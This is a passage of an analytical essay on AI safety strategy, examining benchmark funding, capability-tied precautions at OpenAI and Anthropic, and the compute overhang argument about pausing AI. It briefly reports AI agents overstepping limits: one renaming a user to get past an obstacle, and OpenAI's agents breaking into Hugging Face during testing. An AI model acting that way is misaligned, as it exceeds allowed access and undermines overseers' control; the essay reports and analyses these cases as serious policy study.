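Their first reactions were less favourable. Only 16 liked the idea instinctively, and 11 felt torn. So several people approved after reflection despite initial discomfort, which suggests they had at least thought about the risk of acceleration.

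One critic said an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra chose the 47 people herself, began her email by saying she wanted to launch the project, and didn't collect the answers anonymously. She also had a lot of influence over funding in the field, so people who hoped for a grant someday had a reason not to object. Christiano, one of the respondents, was married to her, which she disclosed when explaining why his evaluations team couldn't apply for the money.

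The missing replies are a smaller problem. If all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, the count would have been 25 in favour, 18 against and four undecided, still a narrow majority. But a similar calculation can't correct for whom Cotra asked or what people felt free to tell her. The survey is fairly good evidence that the project wasn't one funder's eccentric idea, but weaker evidence that it was a good one, since people in the same field can make the same mistakes.

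### Two pessimists who disagreed

Eight respondents let Cotra publish their ratings, and four of them also shared their comments. Kokotajlo, who has put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%, chose "positive". He wasn't certain that the project would do more good than harm, but he was as confident as he ever gets about AI strategy. His main doubt was whether Cotra had something better to do, which he considered about as likely as not.

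Soares, who expects an AI's abilities to leap ahead of its alignment, answered that he had no idea. He accepted that people probably need to see what AI can do in order to handle it well, but he feared that tests would miss the real problems and make people feel safe. Even if the tests worked, he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for what to do when they found dangerous capabilities.

He expected developers to do one of two things. They might train their models until the warning signs disappeared, or continue to disaster in some other way. Or they might realise how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically and look for another approach, perhaps emulating human brains on computers. If the second outcome was the good one, he would rather people worked on hard limits to AI capabilities straight away. Measurements could help to set such limits and check that developers obeyed them,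 but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

Kokotajlo and Soares both expect AI to become dangerous quickly. They gave different answers about the project, but neither called it harmful. A fast takeoff can make measurement more valuable, because people with little time need the warning sooner. Soares doubted the project because he didn't expect the warning to change what anyone did, and someone who expects a slow takeoff could share that doubt.

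Habryka leaned positive, but his support depended on what the money would buy. He was happy with small training runs costing less than about $1 million. A $5 million project to train frontier models in many game environments seemed bad to him because it would produce the kind of agent he feared, whatever the researchers learned from measuring it.

### Did a grant for measurement build a better agent?

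Open Philanthropy awarded $25 million through its call for benchmarks. It excluded projects that mainly aimed to design better agents, but acknowledged that some projects might improve agents incidentally, because researchers need a decent agent to measure what a model can do. Critics later pointed to two grants for professors who also develop agents. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* describes one, for $1,045,620, as support for a test of agents on software engineering. The other went to Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon University, who co-founded the company that develops OpenDevin. One critic inferred from his role there that the grant was directly funding OpenDevin.

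The funder's record doesn't support that. According to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*, the $547,452 was for a benchmark of web-based work done by software engineers, managers and accountants. The entry mentions agents only as something to test, not to build. The grant almost certainly produced TheAgentCompany, the simulated office, since Xu and colleagues, who include Neubig, thank Open Philanthropy for a grant and cover the same kinds of work.

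TheAgentCompany tests AI agents in a simulated small software company with its own code repository, shared documents, project tracker and chat system, where language models play the agent's colleagues. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours writing its 175 tasks. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of them, at an average cost of about $4 per task.

The critics still had a point, because a grant for measurement gave useful feedback to people who were building a more capable agent, even though there is no sign in the record that it paid for the agent itself. Xu and colleagues used OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, as their main test agent, and four of them, including Neubig, also helped write the OpenHands paper. They found that the agent got stuck on a welcome message because it couldn't click the button to close it, which a developer would want to know. They also presented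 their results as a baseline for developing both models and agents.

The benchmark could also draw developers towards new kinds of work. Agents did better on programming than on office jobs that most people find easier, such as filling in spreadsheets or collecting information from colleagues. Xu and colleagues suspect this is partly because well-known programming tests have led companies to concentrate on programming. If so, a respected test of office work might make models better at it. But the benchmark also exposed the agent that renamed a user to get around an obstacle, and it would be hard to test an agent thoroughly enough to find that sort of behaviour without also finding things to improve.

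### Warnings that come gradually

A benchmark gives useful warning only if its scores rise before the danger arrives. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred tests on which agents would improve fairly continuously, with easy, medium and very hard tasks and partial credit for unfinished work. It admitted it didn't know how to guarantee this, because models had recently gone from below 10% to above 50% on several benchmarks very quickly.

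Suppose a government plans to act when models reach 50% on some test, and needs a year to prepare. If the yearly scores are 10%, 20%, 35% and 55%, officials can see the threshold coming. If the scores are 5%, 6%, 8% and 60%, models pass the threshold before officials know they need to prepare.

A sudden rise can come from the scoring as well as from the AI. In TheAgentCompany, the score for a task is

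0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three of four points scores 0.375, and an agent that earns the fourth point scores 1. The rule sensibly rewards finished work, but it turns a small improvement into a large jump. The opposite problem is a test that runs out of hard tasks, as METR found in 2026 when it warned that its estimates of how long a task models can complete were unreliable above 16 hours.

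### Precautions tied to measured capability

Cotra's hope of tying precautions to what models can do depends on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Open Philanthropy argues that this approach suits people with a range of beliefs about AI progress, because the precautions apply only once a model reaches that level. Someone who expects no dangerous AI for decades can agree to it without giving up much. By 2026 the leading companies had models capable enough to test the approach.

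At OpenAI, the measurements did lead to precautions. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level of its safety framework for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

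This is the best example so far of the benefit that Christiano and Cotra had promised, but measurement may not be the only cause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, less than two months before the designation. Christiano had conceded that a dramatic incident could influence people more than published capabilities would, and nobody can tell how cautious OpenAI would have been without one. The restriction was also narrow. It limited what customers could do with Astra but did not hold back the rest of the model for long, and limits on customers don't stop a model from misbehaving during the company's own tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

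Anthropic, by contrast, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the best-known if-then commitments, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, with a weaker promise to act on that information.

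This fits Soares's worry about having no workable plan. A better test of Anthropic's own models wouldn't have saved the pledge, because whether the company would now pause depends on its lead over competitors. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in late September, when it paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident and later complained that the pause had put it at a disadvantage. Companies seem willing to restrict a feature when a test shows it is dangerous, since they can still sell everything else. They are much less willing to stop building, because they would lose ground to competitors.

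If progress is continuous, restrictions like those on Astra may help a good deal, because a company can tighten them with each model and learn where they fail. Before a sudden jump, a company might have to stop because of an ambiguous result, with no visible harm and rivals close behind. A pledge made in advance would matter most then, but Anthropic no longer pledges to stop if rivals are close.

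## The compute overhang argument

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but some people think a pause would be dangerous even if every company joined, because computing power would build up and AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. On this view, developers make the world safer by using new computing power as soon as they get it. Defenders of RLHF or published benchmarks usually treat faster AI progress as a downside that the benefits outweigh, whereas people who worry about compute overhang think faster progress can itself make the world safer.

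### Three things people mean by it

The oldest meaning of "compute overhang" concerns how many copies of an AI the available hardware could run. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined that chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, there is enough cheap hardware to run a huge number of AIs, which could soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, where the software comes first and the hardware to run it is so expensive that powerful AI stays rare for a while.

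Large language models already leave a gap of this kind, because training one takes far more hardware than running it. A reader of AI Impacts guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run, so the training hardware could run about 1,250 copies. The gap also widens as models grow. The same reader reckoned that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the hardware that trained it can run three times as many copies. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) expected that the hardware used to train an AGI-level language model would be able to run millions of copies at once.

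*Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that its author's friends gave several different answers when asked what the phrase meant. It suggests using the phrase in a second sense, for how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. A legal limit on training runs would create this kind of overhang if chips kept improving while the limit was in place.

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the phrase in a third sense, for new algorithms that run far more efficiently on existing hardware than the old ones did. If the first AGI is inefficient, a better design might soon do the same work with a fraction of the computing power.

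These could be called the copying overhang, the training overhang and the efficiency overhang, and a policy that shrinks one can enlarge another. Suppose that training an AGI takes 10,000 units of computing power with today's algorithms, that the world has exactly 10,000 units, and that ten more years of research would cut the requirement to 100. If developers use all 10,000 units, they get AGI now and leave no training overhang. They do leave an efficiency overhang, because better algorithms could still make the AGI a hundred times more efficient, and it might find those algorithms itself. If a government instead caps training runs at 100 units, AGI comes ten years later, after researchers have already made that efficiency gain. The training overhang is then at least a hundredfold, because the other 9,900 units are still available. The copying overhang is large in both cases.

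### The "safest quadrant"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He divided the possible futures into four, by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff was "the safest quadrant". He expected shorter timelines to make coordination easier and to leave less compute overhang, which would slow takeoff. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

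It isn't clear which overhang he meant. If AGI came very soon, companies wouldn't yet have done the largest training runs they could afford, so the training overhang would be big. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* thought he might have meant the efficiency overhang, but an early AGI would probably use cruder algorithms, which would leave more room for improvement. His claim is most plausible for the copying overhang, because there would be fewer chips in the world to run an early AGI on.

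In a 2023 LessWrong post, two outsiders tried to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning. They pointed out that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even safer than one that starts soon, because people would get the same useful years near the end and more time beforehand. So the case for hurrying depends on a slow takeoff being *more likely* if AGI comes soon. They thought it might be, partly because only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all Western and most openly worried about the risks, but they didn't fully accept the case. One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that the proposed policy was simply for companies to go faster.

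The part of the case that concerns overhang has five premises:

1. The amount of computing power that developers can use limits what AI can do.
2. If developers hold back, computing power keeps accumulating anyway.
3. When they stop holding back, they quickly catch up with where AI would otherwise have been.
4. AI becomes dangerous during the catch-up.
5. Most of the useful safety work needs systems close to the dangerous level.

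If all five are true, holding back gives people extra years with weak systems but less time with the informative ones, so moving early is safer.

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose applied the overhang argument to proposals for a pause in AI development. She thought that nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast, discontinuous takeoffs. She expected progress to be gradual by default, and feared that a pause would make it sudden. She argued that governments would probably leave chip development alone because so many industries use the same chips, so hardware would be 16 times as good after ten years and 256 times as good after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all of that improvement for training. She also thought that a pause would hold back safety research by confining it to models like GPT-4, and would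 drive AI development underground or into less careful countries.

### What holds AI back

Speeding up AI progress doesn't necessarily slow takeoff. A participant in the discussion of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety* showed this with two thought experiments. If the next century's technical and economic progress all happened tonight, extremely powerful AGI would exist tomorrow, and takeoff would have lasted a day. If instead everyone hibernated for twenty years and then carried on where they had left off, AGI would come twenty years later, but takeoff would be just as fast.

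A speed-up therefore smooths takeoff only if some bottleneck still prevents AI from making the whole advance at once. People who make the overhang argument usually think this bottleneck is the world's supply of chips. If they are right, developers can use all the chips they have and improve their algorithms without causing a leap, because the next big advance has to wait for more hardware. They should then be especially opposed to building chips faster, since that would weaken the bottleneck their argument depends on.

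Altman was planning new chip factories, a scheme that people in the discussion put at $7 trillion. Bostrom had warned against faster hardware progress a decade earlier. According to the summary of his book in *Superintelligence 27*, he thought it would leave more overhang when machine intelligence arrived, make the intelligence explosion faster and give people less chance to respond, so it was probably bad on balance. Christiano's calculation supports a similar conclusion, since he expects *c* to be negative for hardware.

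Defenders of the plan replied that the danger comes from idle chips, and that new AI chips wouldn't be idle. One of them, who worked on such chips, imagined investors ignoring AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper. Hardware that once cost $7 trillion would then cost $27 billion, and somebody might casually train an enormous model on it. If developers instead use new chips right away, they see what slightly larger models do and can react. He added that AI chips suit particular kinds of network, so a radically different AI might not run well on them.

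That is a fair reply about the training overhang, but it does little to address the copying overhang. If a dangerous AI is the same kind of network as today's, chips designed for today's networks will run copies of it well.

It is also unclear why a large reserve of unused hardware would exist if nobody has imposed a pause. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, found it surprising that developers would reach human-level AI without already having bought plenty of hardware, if hardware is cheap and useful. Another suggested that weaker AI might be unable to use it, but admitted that something other than the overhang would then have to explain why AI suddenly becomes able to. Without a pause, an overhang can make a jump in capabilities larger, but it gives little reason to expect one.

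### Whether computing power would pile up

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, makes the most detailed reply to the case against a pause. It first disputes the premise that computing power would keep accumulating during a pause. It argues that AI companies are large customers for chips and would buy fewer if they couldn't train bigger models. Chip-makers would then build fewer factories and spend less on research. Investors would put less into AI software and into the tools for running large clusters, and fewer people would enter the field. When the pause ended, everything that drives AI progress would be behind where it would have been without a pause.

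Critics thought he was exaggerating the effect. Video game sales had paid for much of these chips' development before AI companies wanted them, and people would keep using existing models, which also need hardware. Chip research takes years to respond to a fall in demand. One critic thought a pause would put people off joining the field only if it lasted five years or more and everyone expected it to continue.

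The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the chip shortage of 2023. The author took it as a sign that chip-makers were cautious about expanding even in a boom, so they would be even more cautious during a pause. A critic attributed it to physical limits on how fast factories can be built, and to Nvidia's near-monopoly, which gave the company a reason to produce less and charge more. If the critic is right, production was already below demand, so a moderate fall in demand might hardly reduce output.

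The author's argument is strong if the pause stops all AI research. But a more sympathetic reader thought the only realistic pause was a limit on the largest training runs, which would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. Chips and algorithms would improve almost as fast as before, because current models already make money. Companies outside the leading group would also have time to learn what the leaders know, so more of them would be ready to race when the limit ended.

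### How quickly developers would catch up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a limit on training runs ends. In one, progress has an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as they can. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind where it would have been. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

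It does give reasons to doubt that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, so a run ten times larger than any before it would go less well than if they had scaled up gradually. A pause also interrupts the feedback loops through which better AI brings in money and staff and speeds up research. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that many of the remaining steps may have to happen in order, and could take nearly as long after a pause as without one.

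Its author also distinguishes two claims that people tend to confuse: that a pause helps less than it seems to, because some of the delay disappears afterwards, and that a pause does net harm. He thinks the second claim needs much stronger evidence, because a pause directly delays dangerous AI, and an indirect effect would have to outweigh that.

Whether a pause does harm depends on how quickly developers use up the overhang compared with how long the dangerous period would otherwise have lasted. Suppose a slow takeoff would have given researchers two years with nearly dangerous systems, and a three-year pause starts just before that. If developers then cover the same ground in one year, the pause has added three years but removed one of the two late years, so it does harm only if late time is worth more than three times as much as paused time. If they need only two months, the pause removes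 22 months of late time and does harm if late time is worth more than about 1.6 times as much. Christiano's guess of 2 falls between these thresholds, so someone who accepts it should oppose the pause if catch-up takes two months and support it if catch-up takes a year.

A sudden catch-up also requires the limit to end suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways this could happen: the law expires, a court strikes it down, or the government repeals it because it fears a foreign rival's progress. Raising the limit a little each year would avoid a sudden catch-up. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this, and noted that even with such a limit, the hardware available for training would grow faster than it naturally would. One critic replied that she was attacking a proposal nobody had made, since supporters of a pause wanted it to last until stronger international rules could replace it.

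### Where the danger lies

Even a fast catch-up does harm only if AI becomes dangerous during it. If the dangerous level is far above anything the stored-up hardware can reach, AI makes a harmless leap and returns to its normal pace well before it becomes dangerous. If developers would otherwise have built superintelligence during the pause, the pause delays it. The overhang argument is strongest between these two cases, but nobody knows where the dangerous level is.

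Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, object that keeping the world's hardware busy doesn't keep AI progress gradual, because intelligence probably has thresholds. They imagine an AI that takes a large share of the world's computing power to run. The overhang argument implies that this would be fairly safe, since there is no spare hardware for a second one. But the AI might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand smarter AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than a person, could follow quite quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect plenty of room for improvement, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb.

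The compute overhang argument also applies to hardware that is busy with training. When the training ends, that hardware becomes free to run many copies of the trained model. A company that uses every chip it can get for one training run therefore removes the training overhang but creates a copying overhang when the run ends.

People who expect continuous progress would answer the example of the single clever AI by saying that slightly weaker AIs would have come first, and people would already have used them to find many of those better algorithms and designs. Someone in the discussion of Altman's chip plans made the same point about power in general, arguing that if AI agents already guard everyone's finances and work at the frontier of physics and biology, the first AGI will find fewer easy opportunities left. This repeats Christiano's argument about the slightly worse version and is no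 stronger here. It also doesn't answer the point about training hardware, which holds even when progress is smooth. A reply on AI Impacts' blog suggests that small changes in the gap between training and running costs matter little for decisions, and that the running cost itself matters more. If so, using up compute early reduces the danger from copies only if it brings powerful AI while running it is still expensive.

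To support the claim that safety work has to happen close to the dangerous level of capability, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She thought most of what they produced was useless or misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that building more AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make an AI care about what its designers want.

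### A three-year pause

One critic of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated the overhang that a three-year limit on the largest training runs would create. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was four times as good as the 3090 at running AI models, and he assumed that three more generations would arrive in three years, making hardware 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as powerful per dollar. He also assumed that algorithms would improve at least as fast, for another factor of 64, and that companies would double what they were willing to spend each year, for a factor of 8. Multiplying these gives a 32,768-fold leap, which he thought anyone should agree is risky.

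The hardware figure is much too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three years covers about one and a half generations. At a fourfold improvement per generation, that is a factor of 8. By Belrose's figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, which is a factor of only 2.3 in three years. Even if it now doubled every 18 months, the factor would be 4.

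Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. The table uses an assumed rate of threefold a year, a little below the critic's. It uses his figure for spending wherever companies can keep selling and improving AI. It uses the 2.5-year doubling time for hardware.

| Growth over three years | Critic's estimate | Limit on large training runs | Halt to all AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 64 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
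| Algorithms | 64 | 27 | 1 |
| Spending | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | about 32,800 | about 500 | 2.3 |

A limit on large runs would still leave an overhang of about 500-fold, but most of it wouldn't come as a sudden jump. Developers can use better algorithms in models below the limit as soon as they find them, so AI would keep improving during the pause. Only the gains from extra hardware and money have to wait until the limit ends, and together they come to 2.3 × 8, or about 18-fold. That is much less than the 250-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The jump could be larger than 18-fold because some algorithms help only in very large models, and those gains would arrive with the hardware. It could also be smaller if companies that can't train bigger models buy fewer chips.

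If all AI research halted, hardware would still improve for other customers, but nobody would find better algorithms, and investors would see no new results to justify spending more. The overhang would then be a factor of 2.3, less than a year's normal growth in the size of training runs at these rates. If investors came back with eight times the money anyway, the overhang would again be a factor of 18, but they would have to wait for manufacturers to make most of the chips.

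The overhang argument is strongest against a limit on large training runs, which is also the kind of pause governments are most likely to adopt. A total halt would leave little overhang but be far harder to enforce.

Governments could also spread out the eighteenfold increase. At the assumed rates, hardware and spending together let the largest training run grow about 2.6-fold a year. If governments raised the limit fourfold a year after the pause, developers would need about seven years to use up the backlog. Training runs would grow faster than usual throughout, as Belrose warned, but without a single leap.

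### A smoother curve or a nearer threshold

If the largest training run now uses 1 unit of compute, training runs grow tenfold a year, and AI becomes dangerous at 1,000 units, then the danger is three years away. People who expect continuous progress think systems between 100 and 1,000 units will be similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from, which gives researchers one very useful year. Those who expect a discontinuity think researchers can't learn much about the dangerous systems from any system below 1,000 units.

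A government now freezes training runs at 1 unit for three years. When the freeze ends, developers use the stored-up computing power to reach 1,000 units in three months, with each tenfold step taking one month. For someone who believes in continuity, the useful year has shrunk to a month. In exchange, they get three years of studying weak systems and a three-month delay in the danger, which is much worse than using the computing power as it came. Someone who believes in a discontinuity never expected to learn anything in that useful year, so they lose nothing. They care about the date when AI crosses the threshold, which the freeze delays by three months. Using computing power early would bring that date forward again.

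If developers can't catch up after the freeze, the two have nothing to disagree about. Growth resumes at tenfold a year, AI reaches 1,000 units after six years instead of three, and researchers still get their full year between 100 and 1,000. The overhang then gives a believer in continuity no reason to oppose the freeze, and they would do better to argue about what researchers could achieve in the three extra years.

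## How the overhang argument has fared

No government has yet frozen large training runs, so nobody knows how quickly AI would catch up after a freeze. Some indirect evidence comes from other technologies that stopped and restarted, from what OpenAI has done in the nearly four years since Altman made his argument in 2023, and from two leading companies that briefly held back some of their own training in 2026.

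### Technologies that stopped and restarted

In 2023 Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for cases of overhang and concluded, in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, that there were none. He reviewed 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, which together provided several hundred graphs of technological progress. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

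To count as an example of overhang, a technology had to be improving along a clear trend until something outside it, such as a war or a new law, halted progress. An important input had to keep improving during the halt, as computer chips might during a pause in AI. When progress resumed, the better input had to cause very fast growth that returned the technology to its old trend.

The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody set a new one between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War had diverted industry, and the record then rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Speeds rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend. Even the most expensive of these cars cost only tens of millions of dollars.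 Heninger thinks that if land speed had been more important, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner and the jump would have been smaller.

The graph of optical cable capacity looks even more like overhang, but the delay was technical. Most new generations of cable needed one big design change, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as engineers exhausted one design and then moved to another. Heninger excluded both cases because nothing external had interrupted progress in either technology.

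American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, was a real ban that ended. Industry became much more productive in those years, so alcohol might have been suddenly cheap afterwards. Heninger couldn't find comparable costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had become much cheaper. (They were also poorer in 1933, so this is weak evidence.)

Some readers thought he had found overhangs but refused to call them that. In the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, he replied that he had shown only the cases that looked most like overhang and had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like it. One reader proposed nuclear power as a real case, since engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. But the recovery this reader expected is much gentler than the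 one people fear from AI. If governments relaxed the rules, the reader thought, growth would be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce, mines and factories, and would speed up only later.

Heninger used nuclear power as evidence against an overhang. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, before safety rules tightened. If the achievable cost had kept falling at that rate despite the rules, lifting them today would make reactors about a million times cheaper, but even enthusiasts hope only for a factor of ten. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because he fitted the trend to the years from 1963 to 1966, and he concedes that it probably wouldn't have lasted.

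The relevant sample is also smaller than the several hundred graphs. A graph tests the overhang argument only if something external stopped the technology while its main input kept improving. Heninger doesn't count how many graphs meet this condition, and he describes only a handful of possible cases. Those cases give some reason to doubt that AI would return to its old trend after a pause, but not much reason to rule it out.

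His evidence about bans is more useful. The overhang argument applies only if a ban ends completely, and governments rarely end one that way. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference the following year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of these have since been loosened, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A pause in AI that ended like this would leave developers less free to use whatever hardware had built up.

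A reader of AI Impacts gave the best reason to set the historical record aside. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so no overhang builds up when that research stops. AI progress may instead be limited by computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not AI development pauses.

Land speed was a case of this kind, and it did partly catch up. But record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engine makers had no reason to notice when the record attempts stopped. AI companies are among the main buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some other kinds, so chip makers would notice a pause. However, someone in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a faster plane can't help design the next one. If AI can do some of the research needed to catch up, it might recover faster than any technology Heninger looked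 at.

### OpenAI's demand for chips

In 2023 Altman gave a smaller compute overhang as one reason to want AGI soon. About a year later he was trying to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres. According to Epoch AI, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. That was more than 400 times the value of all the computing power Epoch AI thought OpenAI had in 2025, a little over $15 billion.

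OpenAI never got its $7 trillion, but it has expanded quickly. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on computing power grew by a factor of 2.2 in a year, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by around 2030. Its competitors have raised money on a similar scale. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion in one round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

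In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, Soares and Yudkowsky call the overhang argument Altman's "excuse" for rushing ahead, and say that his drive for more hardware showed it to be hollow. They use the episode to illustrate how the heads of AI companies will pick up any argument that seems to justify racing. They advise giving an argument no extra weight just because an executive has made it.

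The inconsistency is real, because someone who wanted AGI to arrive while chips were scarce would not try to make them plentiful. But this is evidence about Altman's motives, and the overhang argument could be sound even if he used it as an excuse.

The best defence of OpenAI is that it needed the chips to run its hugely popular chatbot, and chips used for that aren't idle. Epoch AI's figures fit this. Epoch thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even though companies' total computing power was growing more slowly, because companies could devote a larger share of it to training. If the total grows 2.2-fold a year, training can grow fivefold a year for two years only if it starts with less than a fifth of the total. The rest must have been used for something else, such as serving users or running experiments.

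The same figures show the limits of the defence. If a company can move chips from customers to training whenever it likes, the chips serving customers are still a reserve. A dangerous AI could also run on them.

OpenAI may have changed its mind. By 2024 it knew far more about the demand for language models, and it could reasonably have decided that a shortage of chips was a bigger problem than a surplus. If so, it also lost one of its reasons for wanting AGI soon. Its other reasons, such as the chance to learn from releases, don't depend on how much hardware exists.

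The boom in chips causes a further problem for the argument, because hurrying can leave an early AGI with more hardware to run on. Altman expected it to find less, which assumes that hardware grows at the same pace however fast AI advances. But successful AI is a large part of why companies order so many chips. Suppose that without a boom AGI takes ten years and the stock of AI chips grows by 30% a year, to about 14 times its current size. With a boom, AGI takes only five years, but the stock grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, to about 50 times its current size. These numbers are invented, apart from OpenAI's growth rate, and a smaller boom would give the opposite answer.

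### Did faster progress lead to slower progress?

Christiano expected an early advance to make later progress slower than it would otherwise have been, because chips, trained people and products take time to catch up. Since ChatGPT's release, investment has soared and progress hasn't obviously slowed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. A METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

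The burst of activity in 2023 did not leave a lull by 2026. This does not refute Christiano's claim, because he was comparing the actual world with one in which the early advance never happened. An invented example, using yearly gains on some measure of capability, shows how progress can speed up every year and still be slower than it would have been without the early advance.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
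|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an early release | 10 | 16 | 24 | 36 | 86 |
| With an early release | 14 | 15 | 22 | 35 | 86 |

People in the world with the early release see progress accelerate throughout. But from the second year on, each gain is a little smaller than it would have been without the early release, and after four years the head start is gone. In this example *c* is 1. People in one world can't see the other row of the table, so no trend in AI progress, up or down, can show by itself whether an early release made later gains smaller.

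METR's finding bears on one part of the overhang argument. Christiano expected research labour, among other things, to lag behind AI, and the more of that labour AI can supply, the less there is to wait for.

Computing power is different, because AI can't yet build a chip factory. Epoch AI estimated how long a company has to wait for more computing power as its total investment grows.

| Investment in computing power | What the company has to do | Approximate wait |
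|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new, cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors prefer to expand in stages, checking that each stage made money before they pay for the next, so longer waits also delay their decisions. Epoch AI calculated that these delays, accumulated over several rounds of investment, would push back the date when OpenAI has a trillion dollars' worth of computing power from around 2030 to around 2035.

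This is the mechanism Christiano had in mind. A company that spends heavily now uses up the quick ways of adding computing power, and then has to build power plants and factories. Epoch AI was confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. It thought the added wait might be only four months for each tenfold increase, and noted that xAI had built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. It also expected slower growth in computing power to slow AI progress overall. Amodei's account of 2026 doesn't fit that forecast so far, since he describes progress accelerating. But he attributes the acceleration to AI's help with research, which could outweigh a hardware slowdown for a time.

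Because data centres and factories take years to build, the effect of a pause also depends on its length. A company that stops training today will still receive the data centres it ordered two years ago, so a pause of a few months would hardly reduce the hardware that accumulates. Over several years, cancelled orders would begin to reduce it, and after the pause developers might have to wait years for new factories before they could return to the old trend. The overhang argument is therefore stronger when it predicts a build-up during a short pause than when it predicts a full catch-up after a long one, although less hardware can accumulate in a short pause.

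### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 some real pauses took place, all of them voluntary and all of them short.

| Company | When | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and tests continued; the largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks were over |
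| OpenAI | 11 days, ending 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October |
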